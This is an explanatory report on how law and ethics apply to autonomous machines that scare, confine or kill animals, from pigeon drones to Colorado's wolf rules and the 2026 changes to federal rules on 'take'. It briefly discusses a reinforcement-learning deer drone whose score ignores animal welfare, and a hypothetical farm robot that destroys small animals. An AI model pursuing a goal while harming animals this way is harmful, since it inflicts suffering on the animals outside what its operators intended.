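# Rules for autonomous machines that deter, move or kill animals

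## What these machines do to animals and why they need rules

Farmers, airports, building owners and conservation agencies use machines to frighten animals away, to steer or confine them, and sometimes to kill them. People still operate many of these machines. An autonomous machine detects an animal, selects a response and carries it out without a person approving each act, so people must decide in advance what it may do, to which animals, and when it must stop.

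*Autonomous Detection and Deterrence of Pigeons on Buildings by Drones* (Schiano, Natter and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for driving feral pigeons off a rooftop. A camera watches the roof, and when a neural network finds pigeons in the picture, a small quadcopter flies to them, hovers for five to fifteen seconds and returns to its base. The researchers ran the system for five days, during which the drone took off 55 times, and compared the results with 21 days without the drone. The pigeons' average stay fell from nearly two and a half hours (8,848 seconds) to under five minutes (290 seconds), according to Wevolver's *Autonomous drones, triggered by a machine learning algorithm* (2022). The researchers reported no harm to the birds.

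Even a drone that only scares pigeons off a roof needs rules on how close it may go to a bird that will not move and how often it may chase the same flock in a day. Professional Pest Manager's *Latest in Bird-Scaring Drone Technology* reports that large flocks often left when the drone took off 40 to 60 metres away, but small groups let it come within a few metres. The detector also sometimes mistook metal objects on the roof for pigeons.

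### Deterring, moving, killing and injuring by accident

It helps to sort the machines by what they do to the animal.

Some of these machines deter animals. A deterrent is a sound, light, movement or other stimulus that people use to make an animal leave or stay away. McNabb reported in *Designed to Fly Like a Falcon, RoBird Takes Aim at Crop-Damaging Birds* (2026) that RoBird, a flapping-wing drone that imitates a falcon, was first used at airports and has now moved to crops. Bird lasers and hazing drones also deter animals. Hazing means actively driving a wild animal away by frightening or annoying it.

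Other machines move or contain animals. A virtual fence is a boundary set by satellite positioning. A collar enforces it by warning the animal and then giving it an electric pulse.

Other machines kill animals. The drone described in DeGeurin's *Mosquito-killing drone blasts bloodsuckers to bits* (2026) finds mosquitoes by sonar, as a bat does, and chases them down. The Felixer, an Australian device, squirts poison onto feral cats.

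The last group injures animals by accident while doing another job. The standard example is a robotic lawnmower that hits a hedgehog at night. HAPPY HEDGEHOG, a prototype mower, pauses when it encounters a hedgehog.

*Passive, Active, and Proactive Systems and Machines* (Bendel, 2022) offers a different classification, based on how much devices intervene: passive machines observe, active machines respond to an animal, and proactive machines would go out of their way to help it. This is useful for designers of protective technology but less useful for writing limits on force, because the "active" class includes both a mower that stops for a hedgehog and a machine that scares wolves away from a herd. The mower needs a rule that prevents contact, while the wolf deterrent, which is meant to frighten, needs a rule that limits how much it frightens the animals.

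The more important distinction here is between intended and unintended harm, which Coghlan and Parker (2023) draw in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*. A mower's maker can aim to injure no hedgehogs. A poison sprayer is meant to kill cats, but its maker can still aim to kill no non-target animals, meaning those it isn't meant to kill. One device can therefore need rules for both intended and unintended harm.

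### From sensing to acting

Nearly all of these machines run the same loop of sensing, classifying, deciding and acting. On the pigeon roof, a camera does the sensing, and a neural network does the classifying by drawing a box around each object it identifies as a pigeon. The software then calculates the birds' location from the camera's position, angle and zoom, and a preset roof height. The decision is to launch once pigeons have been located, and the action is the flight. The cycle took about 116 seconds on average, from detection to landing.

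Each step can fail in its own way, and some devices leave a step out. The crop protection system in *Safe Farming* (2025) uses a motion sensor to switch on ultrasound that the paper calls "unbearable". It has no classifying step, so any bird or other animal that trips the sensor gets the same noise, whether or not it eats crops.

At the other end is *ZoionNET* (2026), an acoustic detector that gives farmers early warning of elephants. It does not act on the elephants at all, but it shows how much care can go into classifying. A small classifier listens all the time and wakes a larger one, which identifies the species, only when an intrusion looks likely. The trigger is an exponential moving average of the small classifier's scores. In its standard form this is

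s(t) = α·x(t) + (1 − α)·s(t − 1)

where x(t) is the newest score, s(t) is the running average, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the newest score weighs. A single odd noise barely moves the average, while a run of high scores pushes it over the threshold.

On a machine that acts, the detection threshold is a welfare setting as well as a technical one. Lowering it makes the machine disturb more animals that it should have left alone, while raising it lets more of the intended animals get through. Aberystwyth University's *Robotic options for deterring birds* calls accurate and reliable detection the first challenge for automated systems. Better detection reduces these errors, but somebody still has to choose which of the two to put up with.

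After acting, the machine should also sense again to check whether the animal has gone. Without that check, it has no signal to stop.

### Who decides, and when

The International Organization for Standardization describes service robots as ranging from "partial autonomy", with some human interaction, to "full autonomy", with no active human intervention. In *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots*, van Wynsberghe and Donhauser (2017) apply that range to robots that work in nature, including robots that take the place of a missing predator. Coarser divisions are more useful for writing rules.

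A person chooses each action of a remotely piloted device, so rules for its use apply to the pilot. Researchers at Washington State University, for example, flew a drone manually over a vineyard to test how well it scared birds.

A machine that acts alone within set limits follows instructions that somebody fixed in advance. The same university later developed a system in which cameras spot birds and launch drones around the clock, with nobody nearby (*Automated drones could scare birds off agricultural fields*, 2022). The judgement a pilot would otherwise use has to be built into the system's settings.

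Many devices fall between the two. *A Hybrid YOLOv5-SSD IoT-Based Animal Detection System for Durian Plantation Protection* (2025) describes a system that detects and classifies animals on camera but leaves the response to the farmer. When it detects an animal, it sends the farmer a message. The farmer can then type a command to play a recording of a tiger's roar, which loops until the farmer types another command to stop it.

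The pigeon drone is also in this middle group. The paper presents it as a fully autonomous alternative to existing methods, but New Atlas reports that a human operator had to authorise each take-off. This was because of the law on flying drones over populated areas, not to protect the pigeons. Removing the operator would shorten the average cycle by about 22 seconds, but would leave nobody watching the birds.

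A further difficulty is that some machines learn how to act from experience. *Geofenced Unmanned Aerial Robotic Defender for Deer Detection and Deterrence (GUARD)* (2025) describes a drone trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and repeats those that earn a higher score. It trains mainly on a simulated farm with virtual deer. The drone gains points for covering the field and deterring deer, and loses points for running its battery down too early. It then chooses for itself when to change route, switch on its deterrent and go home to charge.

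Nothing in that list of objectives accounts for the deer's fear or fatigue, so a chase that exhausts a deer can score as well as one that sends it trotting into the trees. Coghlan and Parker imagine a more extreme case, in which an advanced robot on a fruit farm starts destroying small animals because they threaten the produce. That case is speculative, and GUARD's drone has no means of destroying animals, but its score leaves out their welfare in the same way. A designer can fix this by adding the animal's welfare to the score or by setting hard limits on the machine that learning cannot change, though the limits are easier to check.

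### What counts as harm to an animal

Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, define sentience as the capacity to have good and bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. An animal's welfare is how well its life goes for the animal itself. Welfare applies to individuals, so a cull that helps a species may still harm every animal it kills.

The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, a 2012 statement by scientists, says that mammals, birds and octopuses have the nervous systems needed for conscious experience. More recent studies suggest that fish and crustaceans feel pain. Whether insects are sentient is still disputed, so a reasonable person can worry about drones used against pigeons but not about drones used against mosquitoes.

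Philosophers also disagree about what welfare consists of, and Coghlan and Parker set out the main positions. Hedonists count only pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Desire theorists count whether the animal gets what it wants, so they hold that a fence can harm a hungry deer even if the deer never feels afraid. Objective-list theorists also count health, play, company and control over one's surroundings, so they hold that a collar may harm a cow that seems content.

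In practice these camps often agree, since a terrified animal is badly off on all three accounts. They disagree about death. Some philosophers hold that a painless death does not harm an animal, perhaps because it has no plans that death would frustrate. Others think death can be among the worst harms, because it takes away all the good in the animal's future. If the first group is right, a killing machine's rules need to govern only how the animal dies, but if the second is right, the number of deaths matters too, however quick they are.

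Four kinds of harm come up again and again with these machines, and they behave differently.

A machine can frighten an animal without touching or injuring it, and the animal may not show its fear. *Bears habituate to the repeated exposure of a novel stimulus* (Ditmer, Werden and colleagues, 2019) describes the same group's earlier drone flights over wild American black bears. The bears often did not run or show other signs of fear, but in extreme cases their heart rates rose from 41 to 162 beats a minute. The team knew this only because the bears had implanted heart monitors. The pigeons had no such monitors, and the pigeon study compared how many birds came and how long they stayed. Its report of no harm is believable for injury, but those measures could not have shown whether the birds were frightened.

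In the later experiment the team flew a quadcopter 80 times, at a height of 15 metres, over five captive bears. Every bear's heart rate jumped at least once, by between 41 and 73 beats a minute. By the third week the jumps had mostly faded, and they stayed small after a break of 118 days. This is habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus that has no consequences. It means less stress for the bear, but it is a problem for anyone trying to drive the bear away. Ditmer and colleagues caution that heart rate is only one measure, and that frequent flights may have slower effects they did not test for.

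Pain can be over in a second, as with an electric pulse, and Coghlan and Parker note that such fleeting pain may not amount to a harm. Injury outlasts the encounter and can kill an animal days later, where no camera records the death. Exhaustion builds up over many encounters, even mild ones, as an animal spends energy fleeing and loses time for feeding. Capping the strength of a single stimulus therefore limits pain but doesn't prevent exhaustion. That requires a cap on how often and for how long the machine may act.

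### Why an operator's instructions do not carry over

Suppose a farm manager tells a worker to move some geese off a field without causing them needless distress. The worker holds back after seeing that one goose is limping, that the goslings cannot fly yet, and that the birds at the far end belong to another species. The manager did not need to spell out any of this in the instruction.

A simple machine cannot apply the same sentence until somebody defines "distress" as a quantity its sensors can measure and sets the level at which the machine must stop. The *Safe Farming* device runs on an Arduino, a cheap hobbyist circuit board. Far more capable vision systems exist, and one might well recognise a gosling, but the machine will still treat it like any other goose unless it has a separate rule for goslings.

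Machines may also fail to recognise animals or signs that they are suffering. Coghlan and Parker point out that experienced farmers and stockpersons read signs of suffering and illness that AI could miss, and that when they wrote, the accuracy of automated welfare monitoring in real-world use had largely not been established. They also describe Volvo's tests in Australia, where self-driving software developed on northern animals could not interpret a kangaroo's hop.

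A worker who misjudges a goose makes one mistake, but a machine with a bad rule repeats the mistake at every encounter, as does every other unit with the same software. Target specificity is the share of passes by non-target animals and objects at which the machine correctly does nothing. Even with a specificity of 99%, a device on a path where non-target animals pass 200 times a night will act wrongly about twice a night, or about 730 times a year.

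Machines also have the advantage of consistency. They do not get bored, lose their temper or chase animals for fun, and they can record everything they do. A machine following a good rule may well treat animals better than a tired person would. But the animals' treatment then depends heavily on the rule, and there is little evidence to base one on. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 papers on animals and self-driving vehicles, drones and robots. Only nine were empirical studies of how animals and these machines interact. The review left out farming and conservation drones, so it is most informative about accidental encounters.

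### How much harm, to which animals, for what purpose

Coghlan and Parker observe that designers do not generally build AI to harm people, with the notable exception of weapons, but that deliberate harm to animals is already routine. Rules for these machines are unusual because they have to address deliberate harm. A delivery robot on a pavement can work under a harm-avoidance rule, which forbids a machine to cause harm above a set limit, whatever the benefit. Such a robot may be hard to engineer, but nobody has to weigh injuries to pedestrians against the value of a delivery.

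If the same kind of rule barred a bird-scaring drone from causing any fear, the drone could never fly. If the rule allows some fear, someone has to decide how much, and the answer depends on what the fear is for. Keeping geese out of a jet engine can justify more fear than keeping starlings off a few rows of grapes. This standard is called proportionate force, meaning force that serves a justified aim, is the mildest that will work, and does less harm than it prevents.

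General AI ethics guidelines offer little help with this. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman find that only a tiny number of the hundreds that exist consider animals, and even those tend to take a form suited to people. The Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI, developed from citizen deliberations in 2017, says AI should let individuals pursue their preferences so long as they do not harm other sentient beings. Read literally, that rules out most of the machines described above. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines ask developers to consider the potential impact of their systems on animals, which would not rule out any of these machines.

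The difficulty is greatest for machines that kill. A scaring drone can be set to fly higher, hover for less time or stop after two attempts, but the effect of a poison sprayer can't be reduced once it has fired. The choice of poison affects how the animal dies. All other safeguards have to apply before the machine fires, when deciding which animals it may target and whether the reason for killing them is good enough.

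## What the law already allows

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all lack a general statute on autonomous machines and animals. A machine that scares wolves or poisons cats comes under older laws, whose drafters mostly had in mind a person with a gun, a trap or a stick. Anyone checking whether a machine is legal should start with the protection of the species, because it can rule out an act that every other law permits. The next things to check are the general cruelty law, the rules on the method or device, and the operator's own permit and liability, in that order.

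### The species

In the US, the Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids anyone to "take" an endangered animal. The Act defines taking to include harassing and pursuing as well as killing, so using a machine can violate the Act even if the machine never touches an animal. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act separately protects most native birds. Federal regulations nevertheless let people without a permit scare or herd birds that are causing damage, unless the birds are eagles or belong to a threatened or endangered species.

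EU law is stricter about scaring birds. The 2009 Birds Directive forbids deliberately disturbing wild birds, particularly while they breed, if the disturbance is significant for their conservation. A member state can grant an exemption for purposes such as air safety or preventing serious damage to crops, but only if no other satisfactory solution exists. The exemption must specify the species, method, time and place. The Netherlands requires an exemption to drive away protected birds with a laser, while a farmer in Iowa needs no federal wildlife permit to use the same laser on geese.

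The EU's Habitats Directive of 1992 gives similar protection to other animals, including otters and bats. In 2025 the EU took the wolf off the directive's strictest list, which gave member states more room to allow wolves to be killed, though they may keep tougher national rules.

In Great Britain, the Wildlife and Countryside Act 1981 makes it a crime to kill or injure any wild bird intentionally. Disturbing birds is a crime only for rarer species, and mainly at the nest, but the disturbance can be reckless rather than intentional. The Act therefore allows a drone to chase starlings off a vineyard, but flying the same drone past a barn owl's nest may be a crime.

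Pests often get less protection or none. Colorado, for example, lets people capture or kill most mice, as well as bats, rats, porcupines and ground squirrels, when they create a nuisance or damage property. In England, general licences let people kill listed birds such as woodpigeons to prevent serious damage to crops. People don't have to apply individually, but they must follow the licence conditions. Even where these exemptions remove a species' protection, laws on cruelty and on methods of capture or killing may still apply.

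### Cruelty and "unnecessary suffering"

The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which covers England and Wales, makes it an offence for a person to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering if they knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that the act would cause suffering. To decide whether suffering was unnecessary, a court considers whether the person could have avoided or reduced it, whether the act had a legitimate purpose such as protecting property, and whether it was proportionate to that purpose. The court also considers whether a reasonably competent and humane person would have acted the same way.

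This test works quite well for machines. A court can ask the person who chose the settings all of those questions, and "ought reasonably to have known" covers an owner who never checked what the machine was doing.

The Act protects only vertebrates that belong to a commonly domesticated kind, are under human control or are not living wild. It covers a cow in a virtual fence, but not a fox running from a drone unless the machine catches it. The Wild Mammals (Protection) Act 1996 forbids certain acts against wild mammals, such as crushing, burning and drowning, but only when the person intends to inflict unnecessary suffering, so it does not apply when a robotic mower accidentally crushes a hedgehog.

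American cruelty law leaves similar gaps. The federal PACT Act of 2019 bans crushing, burning and otherwise seriously injuring animals, but exempts predator control and pest control. Colorado's cruelty statute is broader and applies to anyone who knowingly, recklessly or with criminal negligence torments or needlessly kills an animal. But the state's wildlife statutes prevail where the two conflict, which is another reason to check the species first.

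The EU has no general cruelty law for wild animals. A 1998 directive requires farmers to take reasonable steps to spare the animals in their care unnecessary pain, suffering or injury, and member states decide the rest. Germany forbids anyone to cause any animal pain, suffering or harm without a reasonable cause, so the operator of a bird scarer there needs a reason that a court would accept. Whether a reason is good enough depends on whether the force is proportionate.

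### The method and the device

A method can be illegal even when its purpose is lawful. The Habitats Directive bans certain ways of capturing and killing the species it covers, including poisoned bait and electrical devices that can kill or stun. The Wildlife and Countryside Act forbids setting up an electrical device for killing, stunning or frightening if its nature and position are calculated to injure wild birds that touch it. Some methods are regulated separately, for example through the Australian states' regulations on electric collars and the registration of the Felixer's poison.

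The most important US rule on how drones may be used on animals is the Airborne Hunting Act, which forbids using an aircraft to harass any bird, fish or other animal. The Act defines an aircraft as any contrivance used for flight in the air, which is wide enough to include a quadcopter. It exempts people who work for a state or the federal government, or hold a licence or permit from either, to protect livestock, crops or wildlife, among other purposes. A farmer can therefore scare a flock from the ground without a permit but may need one to do so with a drone.

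The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is also relevant to the device. It is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, and it aims to protect the health and safety of people and, "where appropriate", of domestic animals and property. One way for autonomous mobile machinery to meet the requirements is to have sensors that detect any nearby human, domestic animal or other obstacle where a collision could endanger people, domestic animals or the safe operation of the machine.

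A mower's maker therefore has to consider the family's cat. A hedgehog is a wild animal, so the regulation protects it only indirectly, if the mower detects it as an obstacle or if a rule protecting the environment applies. The regulation defines machinery as an assembly with a drive system and at least one moving part, so it probably does not cover a virtual-fence collar or a simple loudspeaker.

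The EU AI Act (2024/1689) requires even less. Its stated aims are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including environmental protection. Its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as employment, policing and education, but not the treatment of animals. An AI system can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product, but the Act defines such components by the danger their failure would pose to people or property. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, which include serious harm to property or the environment. Killing a cow could count as harm to property, but frightening one would not. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists non-human welfare among the things developers may consider when they look for risks, but the code is for makers of the most capable models, not for makers of devices such as bird scarers.

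### The operator's permit and liability

Even if an operator meets the rules on species, treatment and device, they may need another kind of permission. Aviation law is the usual obstacle for drones, and it is why a person had to authorise each flight of the pigeon drone.

Civil liability depends mostly on whether somebody owned the animal. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim for injury to themselves or damage to their property. A farmer whose sheep died because of a software fault might have a claim, at least if the sheep were not solely for business use. Wild animals have no owner who could claim, so their protection depends on public authorities enforcing wildlife law.

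### Wolves in Colorado

Colorado's rules on gray wolves show how these layers fit together. Officials there have written down a scale of permitted force, from flashing lights to shooting. Voters approved Ballot Initiative 114 in November 2020, and the resulting law directs the state's wildlife commission to restore the species, according to Colorado Parks and Wildlife.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Establishment of a Nonessential Experimental Population of the Gray Wolf in Colorado* (2023) sets out the federal rule. Wolves in the state are an "experimental population", a status that lets the agency replace the usual ban on taking with one that has tailored exceptions. Any taking outside those exceptions is still illegal. Federal and state law must both permit the act, according to Colorado Parks and Wildlife's *Denial of Chronic Depredation Permit Application* (2025), a letter refusing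 two ranchers permission to kill wolves.

Hazing that causes no injury is the mildest measure. Colorado Parks and Wildlife's *Emergency Regulations* (2024) allow livestock owners and their agents to haze wolves when necessary to protect livestock or guard animals. The listed techniques include guard animals, cracker shells, fladry (strips of fabric along a fence), and scare devices such as propane cannons, lights, and motion- and radio-activated guard devices. The list therefore explicitly includes machines that go off by themselves when something moves.

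| Act | Permission needed | Main limits | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazing that does not injure | No state permit; federal permission depends on whether it is "opportunistic" | Only to protect livestock or guard animals | 7 days (federal) |
| Hazing that injures but does not kill | Permit for up to one year, after officials confirm wolf activity | Named area and conditions; no fatal injury | 7 days for the hazing (federal); 24 hours for an injury, 72 at most (state) |
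| Killing a wolf that is attacking livestock | None in advance under federal law; state authorisation can be retroactive | Officials must be able to confirm the attack | 24 hours, longer if the site is hard to reach (federal) |
| Killing wolves after confirmed attacks | Written authorisation for up to 45 days | Set number of wolves on specified land | 24 hours, longer if the site is hard to reach (federal) |

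The difference between the first two rows depends on what counts as injury. The federal definition of "non-injurious" excludes any physical damage, even temporary. But the same rule lists throwing a rock at a wolf and releasing bear pepper spray as examples of harassment that anyone may use, so causing pain alone doesn't seem to count as injury.

Heiner (2021), in *Section #1000.A, Chapter W-10 Final Regulations*, similarly explained that, under the first version of the state rule, minor pain or injury from an authorised technique would neither break the rule nor need reporting. Heiner added that a person could chase a wolf to protect livestock, but not for so long or so far that the chase injured or killed it. This is the closest the Colorado texts come to a limit on exhaustion, but it gives no time or distance that a programmer could use. The texts set no limit on fear.

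The 2022 version of the state rule listed rubber buckshot, rubber slugs, bean-bag rounds and cracker shells as ordinary hazing techniques. Of these, only cracker shells were still listed by August 2024. The 2024 text is an emergency correction that lasts at most 120 days, so an operator should check the current state code for the permanent wording.

### Can a machine be "opportunistic"?

Under the federal rule, anyone may harass a wolf at any time if they do not injure it and have taken no "prior purposeful actions to attract, track, wait for, or search out the wolf". The rule calls this opportunistic harassment. Intentional harassment, which is planned in advance, requires written authorisation. Only landowners and people with a permit to use public land can get this authorisation, and only after officials have confirmed wolf activity there.

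A rancher who steps outside, sees a wolf and shouts is plainly acting opportunistically, but one who sends a drone with a thermal camera to search a pasture for wolves is not, even if the rancher is asleep when it finds one. Sending the drone on patrol is a prior purposeful action, so the drone needs written authorisation even if it only flashes a light.

The regulation itself does not limit these authorisations to "nonlethal, injurious" harassment. A summary table in the rule describes them that way, which would leave a harmless drone with no suitable permit, but only the regulation has legal force.

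State law does not exempt the drone from federal law. Heiner explained that Colorado's hazing rule does not regulate locating or observing wolves, including with drones, and that the list of scare devices was not exhaustive. As far as that rule goes, a rancher may look for wolves with a drone and may scare them. But a machine that finds a wolf and then scares it has still searched out the wolf under the federal definition, and the Airborne Hunting Act also applies.

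The motion-activated scarer is harder to classify. Someone deliberately puts it beside the lambing pen, where it does nothing until it detects movement. Read literally, the definition excludes it.

There are good reasons not to read the wolf rule so literally. The device waits for anything that moves, not for "the wolf", and it stays next to the animals it protects. The Fish and Wildlife Service lists radio-activated guard boxes among the non-lethal tools that can work in small areas, and Colorado allows them without a permit. Officials are unlikely to recommend equipment that is illegal to use. A weaker argument is that the device does not "harass" at all. A long-standing federal regulation defines harassment as an act that creates a likelihood of injury by seriously disrupting an animal's normal behaviour, but the wolf rule treats even yelling as harassment.

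A fixed scarer that does not injure animals and reacts to anything approaching the livestock is probably lawful without written authorisation. The case is weaker for a box triggered by the signal from a wolf's radio collar, and weaker still for a camera system that responds only to wolves. Targeting wolves more precisely spares other animals, but it also makes the device look more like one that is waiting for a wolf. Anyone building such a device should get the agency's view in writing.

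A machine may not lure a wolf into range in order to scare it. Colorado forbids using an electronic call or a scent to lure wolves without a permit, and under the federal rule, harassment no longer counts as opportunistic if the wolf was attracted.

### The evidence required before killing

The federal rule lets a landowner kill a wolf that is in the act of attacking livestock or working dogs. Chasing counts as attacking if a reasonable person would conclude that the wolf could bite at any moment. The owner must leave the carcass and the area around it undisturbed, and officials must be able to confirm that wolves had attacked or harassed the animals. Colorado also requires state authorisation, but the Code of Colorado Regulations' *Procedures for Applying for and Appealing a Denied Gray Wolf Permit* let the owner apply after killing the wolf.

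A machine with a camera could document an attack better than most ranchers, but before firing it would also have to assess what a reasonable person would conclude from seeing a wolf run near sheep. The federal rule makes shooters responsible for identifying their target, and shooting a wolf after mistaking it for another species does not count as incidental taking. Under that rule, the owner of a machine that misclassified a wolf as a coyote could not use the error as a defence.

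Killing wolves after an attack is subject to more conditions. The agency may authorise a landowner to kill a set number if officials have confirmed a wolf attack on livestock there in the previous 30 days, found that wolves are routinely present and pose a significant risk, and already authorised lethal removal on the same land.

Colorado added a stricter test for repeated attacks. Colorado Parks and Wildlife's *Chronic Depredation* defines chronic depredation as three or more attacks by the same wolf or wolves within 30 days. "Clear and convincing" evidence, a high standard, must show that wolves caused at least one of the attacks. For the others, the evidence need only show that wolves more likely than not caused them.

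The difficult part is identifying "the same wolf or wolves". In June 2026 state officers killed a wolf without a tracking collar after ten confirmed attacks involving 22 sheep. Colorado Parks and Wildlife's *CPW concludes lethal removal efforts for uncollared gray wolf in Routt County* (2026) reports that visual evidence at the scene confirmed it was the right animal. Three more killings followed in September. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Colorado Announces Killing of Third Yearling Wolf in Three Days* (2026) describes an August killing from one of the packs as random, because neither ranchers nor the state could confirm which wolf had attacked the livestock. The Center is a campaign group that opposes the killings, and *Colorado details September wolf lethal removals* (Fortozo, 2026) reports that the September ones followed chronic attacks. Still, if trained officers struggle to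 tell one uncollared wolf from another, a detector that recognises only the species could not meet this standard.

### What changed in 2026

The federal wolf rule was still in effect in the spring of 2026. Colorado Parks and Wildlife wrote its *Colorado Gray Wolf Annual Report* (2026), which covers the year to the end of March, partly to meet the rule's reporting requirements. Related rules have since changed.

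Colorado temporarily suspended its chronic depredation directive on 30 September 2026, as Colorado Parks and Wildlife announced in *CPW addresses current gray wolf survival rates* (2026). *A Welcome Shift in Colorado’s Lethal Wolf Removal Policy* (Flores, 2026) describes its replacement as a more conservative, case-by-case approach. The three-attack test is therefore not settled enough to program into a machine. Case-by-case decisions are even harder to automate because they have no fixed threshold.

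The federal change is more fundamental because it concerns the meaning of "take". Since 1975, federal regulations had defined "harm", one form of take under the Endangered Species Act, to include some damage to habitat. The Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) removes that definition, effective 14 September 2026. The agencies adopted the reasoning of Justice Scalia's dissent in a 1995 Supreme Court case, under which taking means an act "directed immediately and intentionally against a particular animal".

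On the same day, the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service, Brian Nesvik, issued a memo that applies this reading to every form of taking. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Directive Would Allow Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026), a taking under the memo requires an affirmative act that is intentionally directed at an animal and has a direct and immediate effect on a particular animal, not on a population or on whatever animals may turn up later. In one of the memo's examples, a ship that accidentally hits a whale has not taken it.

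The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024) held a different view two years earlier, when its memo called it an error to read the definition of "harass" as covering only intentional acts. The new position may not last either. National Law Review's *Habitat Modification is No Longer Prohibited "Take" Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) counted three lawsuits against the July rule within days. On 1 October, campaigners asked a court to let them challenge the new memo too, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Legal Filing Challenges Trump Move to OK Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026).

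The new reading matters a great deal for machines that injure animals by accident. The law firm Holland & Hart's *ESA "Harm" Rescission* (2026) concludes that deaths from collision or crushing may no longer count as taking when they result from projects not aimed at animals. An autonomous tractor that runs over an endangered tortoise seems to fit that description. The Colorado wolf rule, however, still excuses an accidental taking only if the person took reasonable care and reported it within 24 hours. The safe course is to follow the written rule, since a later director can withdraw a memo and state law does not depend on it.

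Wolves could also lose federal protection altogether. McKean (2026), in *After Riling Cattle Ranchers, Trump Offers Up Wolf Delisting*, reports that President Trump has directed officials to explore delisting them. Colorado's own ban on harassing and taking wolves would still apply.

### When no person makes the decision

Suppose a rancher installs a machine in April, and in August, while the rancher is asleep, it injures a wolf that nobody knew was there. The law has to attribute the injury to a person, since a machine cannot be prosecuted or hold a permit. The law has not settled who intended the act, whose permit covers it or who has to report it.

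Legal systems differ most on intention. Under the Nesvik memo, the rancher can fairly argue that there was no taking. Installing the machine was an affirmative act, but it was not aimed at any particular wolf, and its effect came four months later. The best reply is that traps work the same way. A trapper sets a device and leaves it for whichever animal comes along, and "trap" is one of the verbs in the statute. If setting a trap is taking, then so is deploying a machine meant to act on wolves. The comparison is weaker for a drone that learns its own tactics, as the deer drone GUARD does, because the owner may not have chosen or expected it to learn to chase an animal to exhaustion.

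In *Commission v Spain* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice considered unattended snares that Spanish hunters could set for foxes in an area where otters might live. The court held that a capture or killing is deliberate if the person intended it or at least accepted the possibility. Spain won on that point because the permit was for foxes and the Commission had not proved that otters were present.

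This standard is demanding for machines. An operator who knows that protected animals use a path, and has read that the detector misidentifies one in every hundred non-target animals that pass, will find it hard to deny having accepted the possibility that the machine would target a protected animal. The same error rate might make no difference under the American memo. In Europe, honest testing therefore creates evidence against the operator, although refusing to test would probably not help in court.

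Some rules depend only on the result. Colorado's rule against fatally injuring wolves through non-lethal hazing doesn't mention intention. The federal wolf rule also forbids anyone to "cause to be committed" any offence under it, which fits a person who sets a machine going. Regulators who want to cover autonomous machines could start with provisions like these, because they don't require anyone to decide what a machine intended.

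Permits are simpler, at least as written, because the machine is a technique that the permit holder uses. The federal wolf rule gives authorisations to landowners and public-land permittees, and "landowner" includes employees and contractors who work on the land. Colorado's rule covers livestock owners and their agents, meaning people who act for them.

But the permit holder may not control the technique. A hazing company could run the machine from another state, and its engineers could use an overnight update to change how it chases wolves. The permit would still be in the rancher's name, even though the machine no longer met its conditions. Neither set of rules requires the applicant to identify the software or to tell the agency when it changes.

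The gap is clearest in the reporting rules. In Colorado "any person who injures or kills a gray wolf" must report it within 24 hours, or within 72 if that is impracticable. If a machine records a collision and nobody reads the log for more than three days, the deadline has passed. An injury the sensors miss won't appear in the log at all. Each instance of opportunistic harassment must also be reported within seven days, so a scarer by a busy pasture could require dozens of reports.

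Under Colorado's rule on the Canada lynx, a protected cat that a machine might injure by mistake, anyone who accidentally injures one while protecting livestock must notify the state within 24 hours. Failing to do so is prima facie evidence of an unlawful taking, meaning it counts as proof unless the person can rebut it. An injury does not count as accidental if it resulted from negligence by the person or their agent or employee. The rule does not mention machines, but an owner who had switched off a machine's alerts would have trouble blaming the negligence on someone else.

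## Deciding whether force is justified and how much is proportionate

Scaring or killing animals can be lawful and still do more harm than good. A farmer who needs no permit to scare geese or kill rats still has to decide whether a machine should do it and how much force it may use. Whoever sets up an autonomous machine has to decide this in advance, whereas courts test whether force was necessary after the event.

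Proportionate force comes down to five questions:

1. Is the aim legitimate and specific?
2. Is there evidence that these animals cause the damage?
3. Would a milder measure work?
4. Is the expected harm smaller than the harm it will prevent?
5. When must the machine stop?

A bad answer to any of them is enough to rule the force out.

A usable aim is one that people can tell the machine has achieved, such as "keep rabbits off the winter wheat until spring" rather than "control rabbits". *The Most Unwanted*, an article on Australian law, criticises pest plans that target the presence of animals rather than the damage they do. Its example is a 2015 national strategy to kill 2 million cats, which was supposed to help 40 threatened species recover but did not explain how.

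Evidence that an animal has caused damage is hard to get. De Ridder and Knight (2024) point out in *The Animal Welfare Consequences and Moral Implications* that foxes eat lambs that died of other causes, so a fox with lamb in its stomach may not have killed any. Filming a fox in a lambing field also does not prove that it killed a lamb.

Milder measures include changing what people do. A sheep farmer can bring the flock in at night or watch it more closely during lambing. The measure has to work, though, and a farmer who has tried it properly and still lost lambs has shown that it isn't enough.

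The machine should stop when the animal leaves, when a set time limit runs out, or when the season or the risk ends. It should also stop if the damage has not fallen after a fixed trial period. The damage may well continue, but the machine would be harming animals without reducing it.

### The consensus principles

Wildlife managers already have something close to an agreed version of this test. According to *From Canada to Scotland* (Moneagle, 2023), twenty experts from five continents settled on seven principles in 2015, and wildlife policies have since recognised them. *International consensus principles for ethical wildlife control* (Dubois, Fenwick and colleagues, 2017) sets out the principles.

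Under the principles, people should first change the human practices that cause the conflict. They should act against animals only when there is evidence of significant harm to people, property, livelihoods, ecosystems or other animals. The action should have a measurable objective that people monitor and adjust, and it should predictably do the least harm to the fewest animals. Community values should inform the decision alongside scientific and practical knowledge. The action should be part of a long-term plan and be justified by the specific situation, not by a label such as "pest" or "overabundant".

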